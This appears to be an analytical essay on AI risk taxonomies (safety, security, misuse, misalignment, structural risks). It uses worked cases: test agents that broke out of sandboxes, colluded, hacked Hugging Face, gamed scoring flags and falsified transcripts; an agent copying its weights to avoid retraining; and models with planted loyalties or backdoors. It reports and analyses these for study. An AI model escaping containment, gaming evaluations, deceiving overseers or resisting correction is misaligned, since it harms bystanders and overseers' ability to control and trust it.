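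Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. Let *θ* be the design of a system, *x* an input and *L*(*θ*, *x*) the resulting loss. Against accidents, the developer chooses the design with the lowest average loss, and against an attacker, the design whose worst loss is lowest:

accidents: min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)]

attacks: min over *θ* of max over *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*)

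Average loss and worst-case loss can favour different designs. Suppose the bank's assistant causes a loss of 1 on one input in a million and no loss otherwise. A more cautious version removes the fault by making customers confirm their identity every time, which takes time equivalent to a loss of 0.01. The original's average loss is 0.000001, ten thousand times lower than the cautious version's, but its worst loss is 1, a hundred times higher.

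This conflict also occurs in practice. Training a model on inputs altered to fool it makes it harder to attack but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Watermarks hidden in AI-generated text or images help people recognise AI output when nobody is trying to hide it, but a determined forger can remove them. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers may pass watermarking laws suited to cases where nobody is hiding AI output and expect them to stop forgers too.

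Frequencies can be hard to estimate even without an attacker. Khlaaf notes that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic. If two parts of a program clash when they use the same data at the same moment, they will keep doing so until someone changes the design. The one-in-a-million figure for the bank's assistant also depends on what customers type. If many of them start writing in another language, the figure could rise to one in a thousand.

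Khlaaf also criticises AI developers for borrowing security terms without the methods behind them. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to stress testing. If a company has done only this probing but tells customers that its model passed a red-team test, they may think the model can withstand an attack.

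### Why risk management needs both

Qi and colleagues don't insist on one set of definitions, but they want anyone who manages AI risks to include both safety and security goals explicitly, because speakers and listeners may make different assumptions about whether "safety" includes security. Their best precedent is medical device regulation. The US regulator already required manufacturers to manage risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

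Confusion between safety and security is greater in languages that use one word for both, such as Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and places, for security. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who can install a fake software update could change what the car's sensors ignore, which would undermine the claim. If reviewers see this only as an *anquan* problem, they may ask for a more thorough list of hazards and never ask how the car checks its updates.

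That could happen, but Zhao offers no evidence that it happens more often in Chinese than in English, where having separate words for safety and security hasn't prevented much confusion. The stronger reason to keep the concepts separate is that people may need to handle them differently. Qi and colleagues recall that the United States found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because the security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own defences.

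### Protecting AI and protecting the country

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or protecting a country from threats that AI makes worse. A company could guard its model perfectly and still sell access to a criminal gang that uses it to find flaws in hospital software. The hospitals would be in more danger even though nobody had attacked the model. A spammer who corrupts a spam filter's training data, by contrast, has attacked an AI system without endangering the country.

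Governments use both meanings. The UK government's response on cyber security for AI covered threats to "AI systems and models", but when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it stressed national security and crime.

Gekker and colleagues note this ambiguity in their agenda. They define AI security as the challenges, capabilities and practices where AI and cybersecurity meet. This includes protecting a model's weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI to defend networks, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. They say AI's broader place in national security strategy is not their main subject. Yet their experts gave the highest importance rating to a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

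According to the agenda, AI companies could defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two or three years. Defending against a hostile state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

The agenda's 18 priority areas include sharing information about incidents, building tamper-proof hardware for model weights, and giving agents only the permissions their task requires. The agenda is convincing as a list of useful projects, but the ranking is less so, because only 14 workshop participants rated importance and seven other experts judged difficulty.

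### When the AI is the adversary

Separating safety from security by intent works best when the attacker is a person. Suppose an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside server to avoid retraining. The company has lost its most valuable secret, as it would if a spy had stolen it, but no human attacker was involved.

One response is to extend security to cover such cases. The US standards agency NIST does this in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Alongside attacks on models and planted backdoors, it lists "uncompromised models" that threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. In its reply, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". The agent has legitimate access, can gather data and influence through steps that are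 each permitted, and has no colleagues who might notice it behaving oddly. A European code for AI providers also treats the model somewhat like a member of staff. As ASIS International reports, the code's requirements on insider threats include background checks on employees and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside systems.

The other response is to reserve the term "security" for defence against human attackers and to call this misalignment, a safety problem. Lin and colleagues put misalignment under safety, as does *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that adopts their definitions. Qi and colleagues also list uncontrolled rogue AI as a safety concern.

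Gekker and colleagues come close to both positions. In their section on AI systems that attack their own hosts, they assume an attacker is directing the AI, though this attacker may be another AI. They add in a note that most of the proposed work would also help if a model attacked without anyone directing it. In their section on mathematical proofs of security, they say outright that models could develop misaligned objectives and work against their developers.

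There is a strong case for applying security methods to AI agents themselves. The bank's one-in-a-million fault was dangerous because someone was searching for it, and an AI can search without any human malice. Gekker and colleagues cite research by Irregular in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled defences when they ran into obstacles. Irregular has a commercial interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible, since an agent that keeps trying until something works may find a weakness that ordinary users would almost never hit.

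Treating the agent as an ordinary insider isn't enough, though. It needs human help to plug in a USB stick, but it can run thousands of probes at once. Familiar safeguards may also fail. If two people must approve a risky action, and each independently misses 1% of bad requests, both will miss only one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, in which case the pair still misses 1%.

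One reason to call it misalignment is that a company can retrain its own agent, study how the agent works or decide not to use it, whereas it can't retrain a foreign spy. Another is that treating the agent as an outsider could help its developer avoid legal responsibility. Qi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company might escape liability if users deliberately got around good safeguards, because their attack could break the causal link between the company and the harm. If an agent counts as an attacker, its developer might try the same defence for something it built.

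A company can therefore, without contradiction, treat its agent as an adversary when testing security controls and as its own faulty product when deciding what to fix and who should pay.

The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that the most common position among those who responded to NIST was to extend current security frameworks to agents instead of creating a new regime. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. However, frameworks limited to the three traditional properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability would miss part of the problem. Suppose a shop's agent learns in training that sales earn rewards, and it talks customers into buying things they can't afford. It leaks no secrets, tampers with nothing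 and is always available, so it counts as secure by those standards.

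## Sorting risks by their source: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

The shop's pushy agent counts as secure, and whether it is safe or aligned depends on whose definitions the shop adopts. But the shop can look for the cause of the problem without choosing definitions. Here the cause is the training rewards, and changing them might fix the agent. Some researchers sort AI risks by cause, which lets them plan their work without first agreeing on how to separate safety from security.

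### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, typically out of malice, for example by faking a video of a politician. An accident meant that a system did something unintended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, although the chain of causes is often much longer.

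They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the railway. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's train schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and to spread it. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to enormous damage even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

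AI could have similar effects. Suppose it helps one country track another's missile submarines. The second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, which would give it a reason to strike first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the resulting war might not involve any AI systems at all.

They distinguish the perspectives by asking whose behaviour would have to change. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing accidents means making an engineer more careful. When the risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce it. They suggest that after an avalanche, similarly, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

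Structural pressures can also contribute to an apparent accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a regulator who penalized switching off the brake.

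The word "accident" was also disputed. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, took its point to be that much of the risk of extinction may come from negligence, which is neither malicious nor quite accidental. Rohin Shah replied that calling a product failure an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" did suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

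### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah later became the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and Dafoe is a co-author. It sorts risks into four areas, mainly by asking "which actor, if any, has bad intent":

- Misuse: the user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give answers that survive its overseers' scrutiny but that it knows are wrong.
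- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a power cut.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. AI companions, for example, might draw people away from real relationships.

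Intent distinguishes misuse and misalignment from each other and from the other two areas. Nobody has bad intent in mistakes or structural risks, so Google DeepMind distinguishes those by timescale. A mistake results from a short sequence of outputs, during which the surrounding society hardly changes. A structural cause operates long enough that people could, in principle, do something about it.

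This changes what "structural" means. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a way of looking at any risk, including apparent accidents, whereas Google DeepMind uses the word for a separate group of risks. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the Uber crash illustrates how competition and career pressure cause harm. By Google DeepMind's definition it probably isn't structural, because one decision to leave the brake on would have prevented it. It would presumably count as a mistake, a category that leaves out the pressure on the engineers.

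The definitions of misuse and misalignment both take the developer's intent as the standard. If a developer builds an AI system to harm people and it works as intended, the system isn't misaligned and its users aren't misusing it. The four areas therefore don't cover every risk, and Google DeepMind calls them "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They can also overlap. For example, a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, in which case Google DeepMind advises starting with the remedies for both misalignment and misuse.

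### What an AI knows

Google DeepMind uses "knowingly" very broadly in its definition of misalignment. According to a footnote, a model "knows" about an instinctive bias it has learned. A model also counts as misaligned if training has left it honestly believing that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Misalignment therefore covers more than deception, because a model can be misaligned without hiding anything.

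According to a second footnote, the condition excludes some concerns that other researchers have called "alignment", including the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people at once, which Critch and Krueger wrote about. Google DeepMind counts most failures of that kind as structural risks.

The exact test depends on why the AI produced the harmful output. A reason is intrinsic if the AI could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training. The model may be unable to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, to detect it. A reason is extrinsic if it lies in the outside world. If an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

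By this test, a lending system is misaligned if it rejects applicants because part of the network responds to their ethnicity, and so is a chatbot that flatters its users. In one experiment that Google DeepMind cites, a user asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked it, and the model's evaluation agreed with the user's 80% of the time. Many people would call the lending problem discrimination and the flattery a quality issue, and neither system is secretly pursuing a plan.

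The test can also be hard to apply. Google DeepMind's everyday example of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. But the model may have registered the sarcasm and ignored it, in which case the reason was intrinsic and the model was misaligned. Classifying the error would require examining the model's internals, for example with a probe.

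The broad definition makes more sense given the proposed remedy, informed oversight. If people knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. In principle they would only have to study the model, whereas for the other areas they also have to study how people use it. But if an AI designed a new compound that turned out to be destructive in a way it never suspected, its overseers could know everything it knew and still have no warning. Google DeepMind draws the boundary of misalignment roughly where this kind of oversight would stop helping, though its researchers don't know whether it will work in practice.

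### The reasons for leaving out mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* addresses harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and proposes remedies only for misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes on the grounds that standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. It also argues that defences built to stop attackers should be strong enough to stop honest errors. It acknowledges that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is high.

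They name two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might invent something catastrophic without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, whose dangers scientists happened to notice in advance. Armed forces might also deploy AI in extremely dangerous settings because they fear falling behind.

The first exception may become common. Elsewhere in the same strategy, the researchers find it plausible that AI will automate scientific research and drastically speed it up. If so, a growing share of the world's inventions would come from the setting where they consider mistakes most dangerous.

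The comparison with human mistakes has another weakness because copies of a model can share a blind spot. If 1,000 hospitals each have a pharmacist with a 1% chance of not knowing a certain drug interaction, about ten of the pharmacists won't know it. If the hospitals all use one AI model with the same 1% chance, either all 1,000 are affected or none are. Google DeepMind recommends introducing AI in stages, which could reveal such an error while only a few hospitals are affected. It also recommends keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and checking its actions before they take effect.

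Those precautions are sensible, but they only help if someone takes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques don't reduce failures enough for many high-stakes settings, and that agents are riskier because people have less chance to intervene. This doesn't refute Google DeepMind's argument, since a high-stakes failure in one hospital is far from a disaster for humanity. The Uber crash is a bigger problem for the argument, because the engineers had a working safety measure and switched it off to look competitive. If safety engineering fails this way, it is less reliable in a race between AI companies than its record in less competitive industries suggests.

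Google DeepMind also expects more capable AI to make fewer mistakes, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. That is probably right, and companies are working to make AI more capable anyway. But greater ability also makes misuse and misalignment more dangerous.

The decision is reasonable for a strategy about severe harm, but it would be a poor guide for a hospital or a regulator, whose ordinary work is mostly preventing mistakes.

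### The reasons for leaving out structural risks

Structural risks are out of scope for different reasons. They vary widely, and examples include people losing a sense of achievement as AI does their work, political and economic responsibility gradually passing to AI systems, and dictators using AI surveillance to stay in power. Addressing many of them requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create, and people may first have to debate politically what would count as a solution.

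The argument about developers is strong and follows almost directly from the definition. If changing one actor's behaviour wouldn't prevent a harm, one company can't prevent it by behaving better. Google DeepMind adds that better alignment techniques would still help, because a regulator could then require models to follow quite vague standards and expect developers to be able to comply.

However, a company that can't prevent a race alone can still take part in it. It can share safety information with competitors, support common standards or make its own plans depend on what others do. Google DeepMind accepts some of this, since it hopes its strategy will help build agreement on standards that prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety".

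The assumption about time is harder to defend. The strategy assumes that structural causes develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, for a response. Yet it also rests on the view that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that automated research could then speed up progress so much that people have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. New norms and institutions usually take years to develop. If AI progress accelerates that much, structural risks could be the ones society has the least time to prepare for.

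### Three official lists

Public bodies have published lists with different categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closest to Google DeepMind's. It has three categories, with eight risks between them:

- Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions cover reliability challenges and loss of control.
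- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report differs mainly in its category of malfunctions, which combines most of what Google DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment. The category covers both an AI that invents a legal precedent and one that escapes human control, although in separate sections. This grouping avoids the need to determine what a system knew. But the two problems may need opposite responses, because making a model more capable could stop it from inventing precedents while making it more likely to escape control.

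The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. It contains two lists. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, companies must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. These are things that AI could damage, whatever the cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the shorter list of risks that companies must always assess:

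- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind deliberately avoided this kind of list. Its researchers wanted to sort risks by abstract features such as intent, rather than by "concrete risk domains" such as cyber offence and loss of human control. The EU's list suits a regulator, who has to tell companies what to test. A company can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but it can't run a test for "misuse" in general.

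The two official bodies also use "systemic risk" differently, as noted in a footnote to the international report. In that report it means a risk from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, while in EU law it means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. If one hacker used such a model to shut down a country's hospitals, that could be a systemic risk under EU law, but the international report would class it as malicious use.

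| Event | Google DeepMind | International report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses AI to shut down hospitals | Misuse | Malicious use | Cyber offence |
| An AI deceives its overseers and escapes their control | Misalignment | Malfunction | Loss of control |
| An AI agent unknowingly overloads a power line | Mistake | Malfunction | None of the four; possibly a risk to safety |
| Companies use AI to replace junior writers | Structural risk | Systemic risk | None of the four; possibly a risk to society |

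*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts research into stages (risk assessment, development and control). All four events in the table would come up at every stage, so the table would need no new row or column. The stages also overlap, as the agenda acknowledges. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons might belong to development or to control, depending on whether one sees it as part of the system or as something added to manage the system.

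*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a guide for policymakers arranged by problem. Its headings include cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy, and under each it lists the relevant research from the main agenda. For cyber misuse, it lists harder tests of what models can do, trial runs in which researchers retrain openly released models to cause harm, monitoring of groups of agents, and faster repair of vulnerable software. Readers can look up either the problem or the method, which is more useful than using a single list for both purposes.

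### From causes to remedies

The best reason to sort risks by cause rather than outcome is that the same harm can call for very different responses. For example, a city could lose power for several reasons. If a criminal used an AI system to attack the grid, the system's developer should look at who has access. If the grid's own AI agent caused the outage to stop its operators from replacing it, the operators need to retrain it or restrict what it can do. If the agent caused the outage because it didn't know about a worn-out cable, the operators need better maintenance records. And if every electricity company had cut its spare capacity to keep up with rivals whose AI systems ran on tighter margins, the city may need a rule that binds all of them.

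The remedies don't separate as neatly as the causes. Google DeepMind recommends monitoring and access restrictions for both misuse and misalignment. The main difference is that the developer monitors users and limits who can use the model to prevent misuse, while for misalignment it monitors the model itself and limits what the model can access. A company could build much of the monitoring and access control as one system.

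Sorting by cause also requires knowing the cause, which may take months to find. The Uber case looked like a vision failure until investigators found the disabled brake. The EU code sensibly sets deadlines for incident reports according to the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if somebody died. The first report has to describe what happened and who was harmed, but the analysis of root causes can follow later.

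Even when a risk is classified correctly, its cause may be one that nobody can remove alone. Suppose a man uses AI to make a fake nude image of a colleague. This is misuse, because he had bad intent and the developer didn't. The developer can respond by blocking such requests, but the man can then download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and modify, and remove its safeguards. He doesn't need the best model to make such an image, and the 2026 Singapore agenda estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

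The agenda considers the science of preventing this kind of abuse fairly mature. The obstacles are that developers haven't adopted common standards and that users can easily remove safeguards. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many AI incidents in general, but that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Google DeepMind's question about bad intent correctly identifies the man as the source of the harm, but it doesn't help his colleague much, because the remedy depends on dozens of developers who intended no harm.

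## Cases that fall under several categories at once

Most schemes would put the fake image case in one category, because only the man who made the image had bad intent, but other cases belong in several. If a misaligned AI agent hacks into another company, the incident could count as a security threat, a safety problem or misalignment, depending on the scheme. A company that assesses its models under the EU's code might have to consider the same incident twice, under cyber offence and under loss of control.

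Counting an event twice because it fits two categories distorts the statistics, but a company loses little by testing one ability for two reasons. Overlap between categories matters more after something has gone wrong, when people have to decide what to fix and who should fix it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Without being told to by any human, many of them got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some of its private software.

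METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents made contact on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

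To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program never checked how agents got their flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

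These findings have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting.

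OpenAI's description of the event changed over the summer. On 21 July, in a post filed under "Security", OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been trying to get the test solutions. By late August, OpenAI was calling the agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks and the incident a "warning shot" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It still named cheating by looking up solutions as a primary driver, but added that many agents had kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

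On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

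### Five ways to file it

| Label | What went wrong | Remedy | Who would own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Intruders got into Hugging Face's servers | Repair the software and replace exposed passwords | Security teams at both companies and their suppliers |
| Misalignment | Agents cheated and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their tasks | Change the training | OpenAI's alignment and training researchers |
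| Failure of containment | Agents reached the internet and one another | Stronger isolation, monitoring and a faster shutdown | The team that runs the research computers |
| Evaluation error | OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a lot of time | Remove broken tasks and let agents give up | The evaluation team and the test's authors |
| Negligence | Staff let testing continue after warnings | Clear rules for stopping, court orders, liability | OpenAI's leaders, regulators and courts |

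For Hugging Face, this was plainly a security breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when the company announced the intrusion, it knew that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model they ran on. Hugging Face had to fix the same vulnerabilities whether a criminal or a runaway test was behind the attack, so a rule that separates safety from security by intent did not help its staff at that point. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, chief executive Clement Delangue later asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

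Treating the problem purely as a security matter had already failed once at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents took over a piece of internal software in late June and, on 4 July, overloaded it until it stopped working. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. Nobody had changed what the agents did when they got stuck, however, and when testing resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet the next day.

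Anyone who classifies the event as misalignment will look at the training instead. OpenAI found that during one training run for the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they should have left alone, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. The agents also seem to meet Google DeepMind's condition that a misaligned AI causes harm knowingly. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Others refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

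If the company's alignment researchers studied this problem, they would be judging their own work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the causes.

Someone who works on AI control would assume that the agents might be misaligned and ask why they could get out. OpenAI already had monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Bonta, who alleges that OpenAI worked without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but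 OpenAI improved this monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and the next incident may look different.

The evaluation was also at fault. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities and work out what protection they would need before release. Later experiments suggested that the instructions and software it normally supplies with its products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. So a test meant partly to help prevent misuse gave misaligned agents the opportunity to attack. Better tasks would help, but people will keep giving agents impossible jobs by mistake, and an agent that attacks bystanders when it gets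 stuck would still be dangerous.

The claims Boone describes, public nuisance and deception, differ in law from negligence but make a similar accusation. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. According to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the other labs have identified it too, that may help Bonta, because a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

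Criminal law may be less useful. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who points out that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. The agents knew what they were doing, but they cannot be prosecuted.

All five labels fit, and addressing any one of the problems they name might have prevented the break-in if done in time. Which problem was the real cause matters little, as long as someone addresses all five.

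### A model with a secret loyalty

Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly adds examples to a model's training data. The finished model gives honest advice on almost everything, but when officials ask it to compare bids for government contracts, it favours the engineer's friends. It hides this from everybody else.

The engineer planted this loyalty by tampering with the data as a trusted employee, which is a security failure. The model then works against the company and the officials, which is an alignment failure. But *alignment* in the narrow sense is a relation between an AI and a particular operator, so whether the model is aligned depends on who counts as the operator. Under the definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the model may be perfectly aligned if we treat the engineer as the operator, since it is trying to do what the engineer wants.

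The company's security team could record every change to the training data and require a second person to approve it. Its alignment researchers could search the finished model for hidden aims. The company needs both, because the person approving changes may miss a few bad examples among millions, and the researchers may never ask the model about government contracts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a related danger that would be even harder to find. During training, somebody might plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the AI is unaware of and that lets them steer it later. A search for hidden aims might find nothing, because the AI wouldn't have any until somebody used the backdoor.

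Now suppose the chief executive ordered the training. The engineer had permission to change the data, so there was no tampering. The model does what its developer intended, so by Google DeepMind's definitions this is neither misalignment nor misuse. The deception is the same, but it falls under fewer categories because someone with more authority ordered it.

### How alignment can make misuse easier

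The engineer with the secret plan uses the same methods as the company's alignment researchers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue a more general version of this point about AGI, meaning future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with its own goals might take over, but a would-be dictator couldn't depend on it to carry out a long plan. Alignment techniques remove that obstacle by making AI predictable and useful, and many of them can also give an AI whatever goals the person applying them chooses.

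They look most closely at two families of techniques. One is learning from feedback. In its best-known form, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these preferences to train a second model, which then scores the first model's answers during further training. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model provides the feedback instead. Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A criminal also wants a helpful and honest assistant. Harmlessness works against the criminal, but a small amount of further training can remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

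The other family is representation engineering. Researchers find the activity inside the network that represents a trait such as honesty and insert it while the model is running to make the model more honest. They can use the same method to make it less honest.

The danger a technique adds depends on who can use it. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to get around its refusals with prompts. Retraining the model requires at least permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can do all three.

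The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is uncertain, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They cite two early experiments in which people with a language model produced plans for a biological attack that were not significantly more workable than those of people with only the internet, as well as later company tests in which newer models did seem to help.

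They don't think the trade-off is inescapable, and they suggest several ways to reduce it:

- Developers could align AI with everyone whose interests matter morally, instead of with its owner. In principle nobody would then be left out, but in practice somebody could still retrain it.
- Partial alignment might be enough to stop an AI from taking over without making it reliable enough for a plotter. It could also fail at both.
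- An AI could keep the goals people have today and ignore later changes. This *static* alignment would make it less useful for a long plot, but the AI would become misaligned if people changed their minds.
- Robustness research tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. It doesn't give anyone finer control over the AI's goals, so it has no obvious direct path to misuse. They also see promise in AI control.
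- Governments could slow the race between developers, require outside risk assessments and clarify who is liable for harm. These measures could reduce both risks.

A good objection is that a truly aligned AI wouldn't help a dictator. Developers can train an AI to resist misuse, and one far more capable than any human should usually succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this would help, but reply that developers may only partly succeed and end up with an AI that follows instructions reliably but that people can still trick. Customers also want assistants that do as they ask. Many safety researchers want AI that people can correct, which means people can also repurpose it.

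The reply is persuasive, but the trade-off is then over how easily people can redirect an AI. An AI that accepts every correction will serve whoever gains control of it, but one that resists correction, though it might frustrate a dictator, would also resist a company's attempt to remove the engineer's secret loyalty. Outcome alignment excludes both results by definition, but that definition gives no method for building a system that accepts only legitimate corrections.

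Alignment may be worth the added risk of misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want people to give up on it. They want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious actors, and tests of AI systems to cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as users.

### When overlap does harm

Suppose two teams look for secret loyalties in AI models, one by checking the training data and the other by testing the models. If each team catches 80% of cases and their misses are independent, they both miss the same case 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%.

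Now suppose each team makes less effort because it knows about the other, and catches only 50%. Together they catch 75%, less than the 80% a single team would catch if it knew nobody else was looking. Overlap is harmless and usually helpful when both teams do the work, but it is dangerous when each assumes the other will do it.

One team's work can also make another's harder. The people who measured OpenAI's models for hacking ability had good reason to switch off the safeguards, but doing so made containment harder. An alignment team that publishes a better way to control a model's goals may also make the misuse team's job harder. If each team reports only on its own category, neither will notice these effects.

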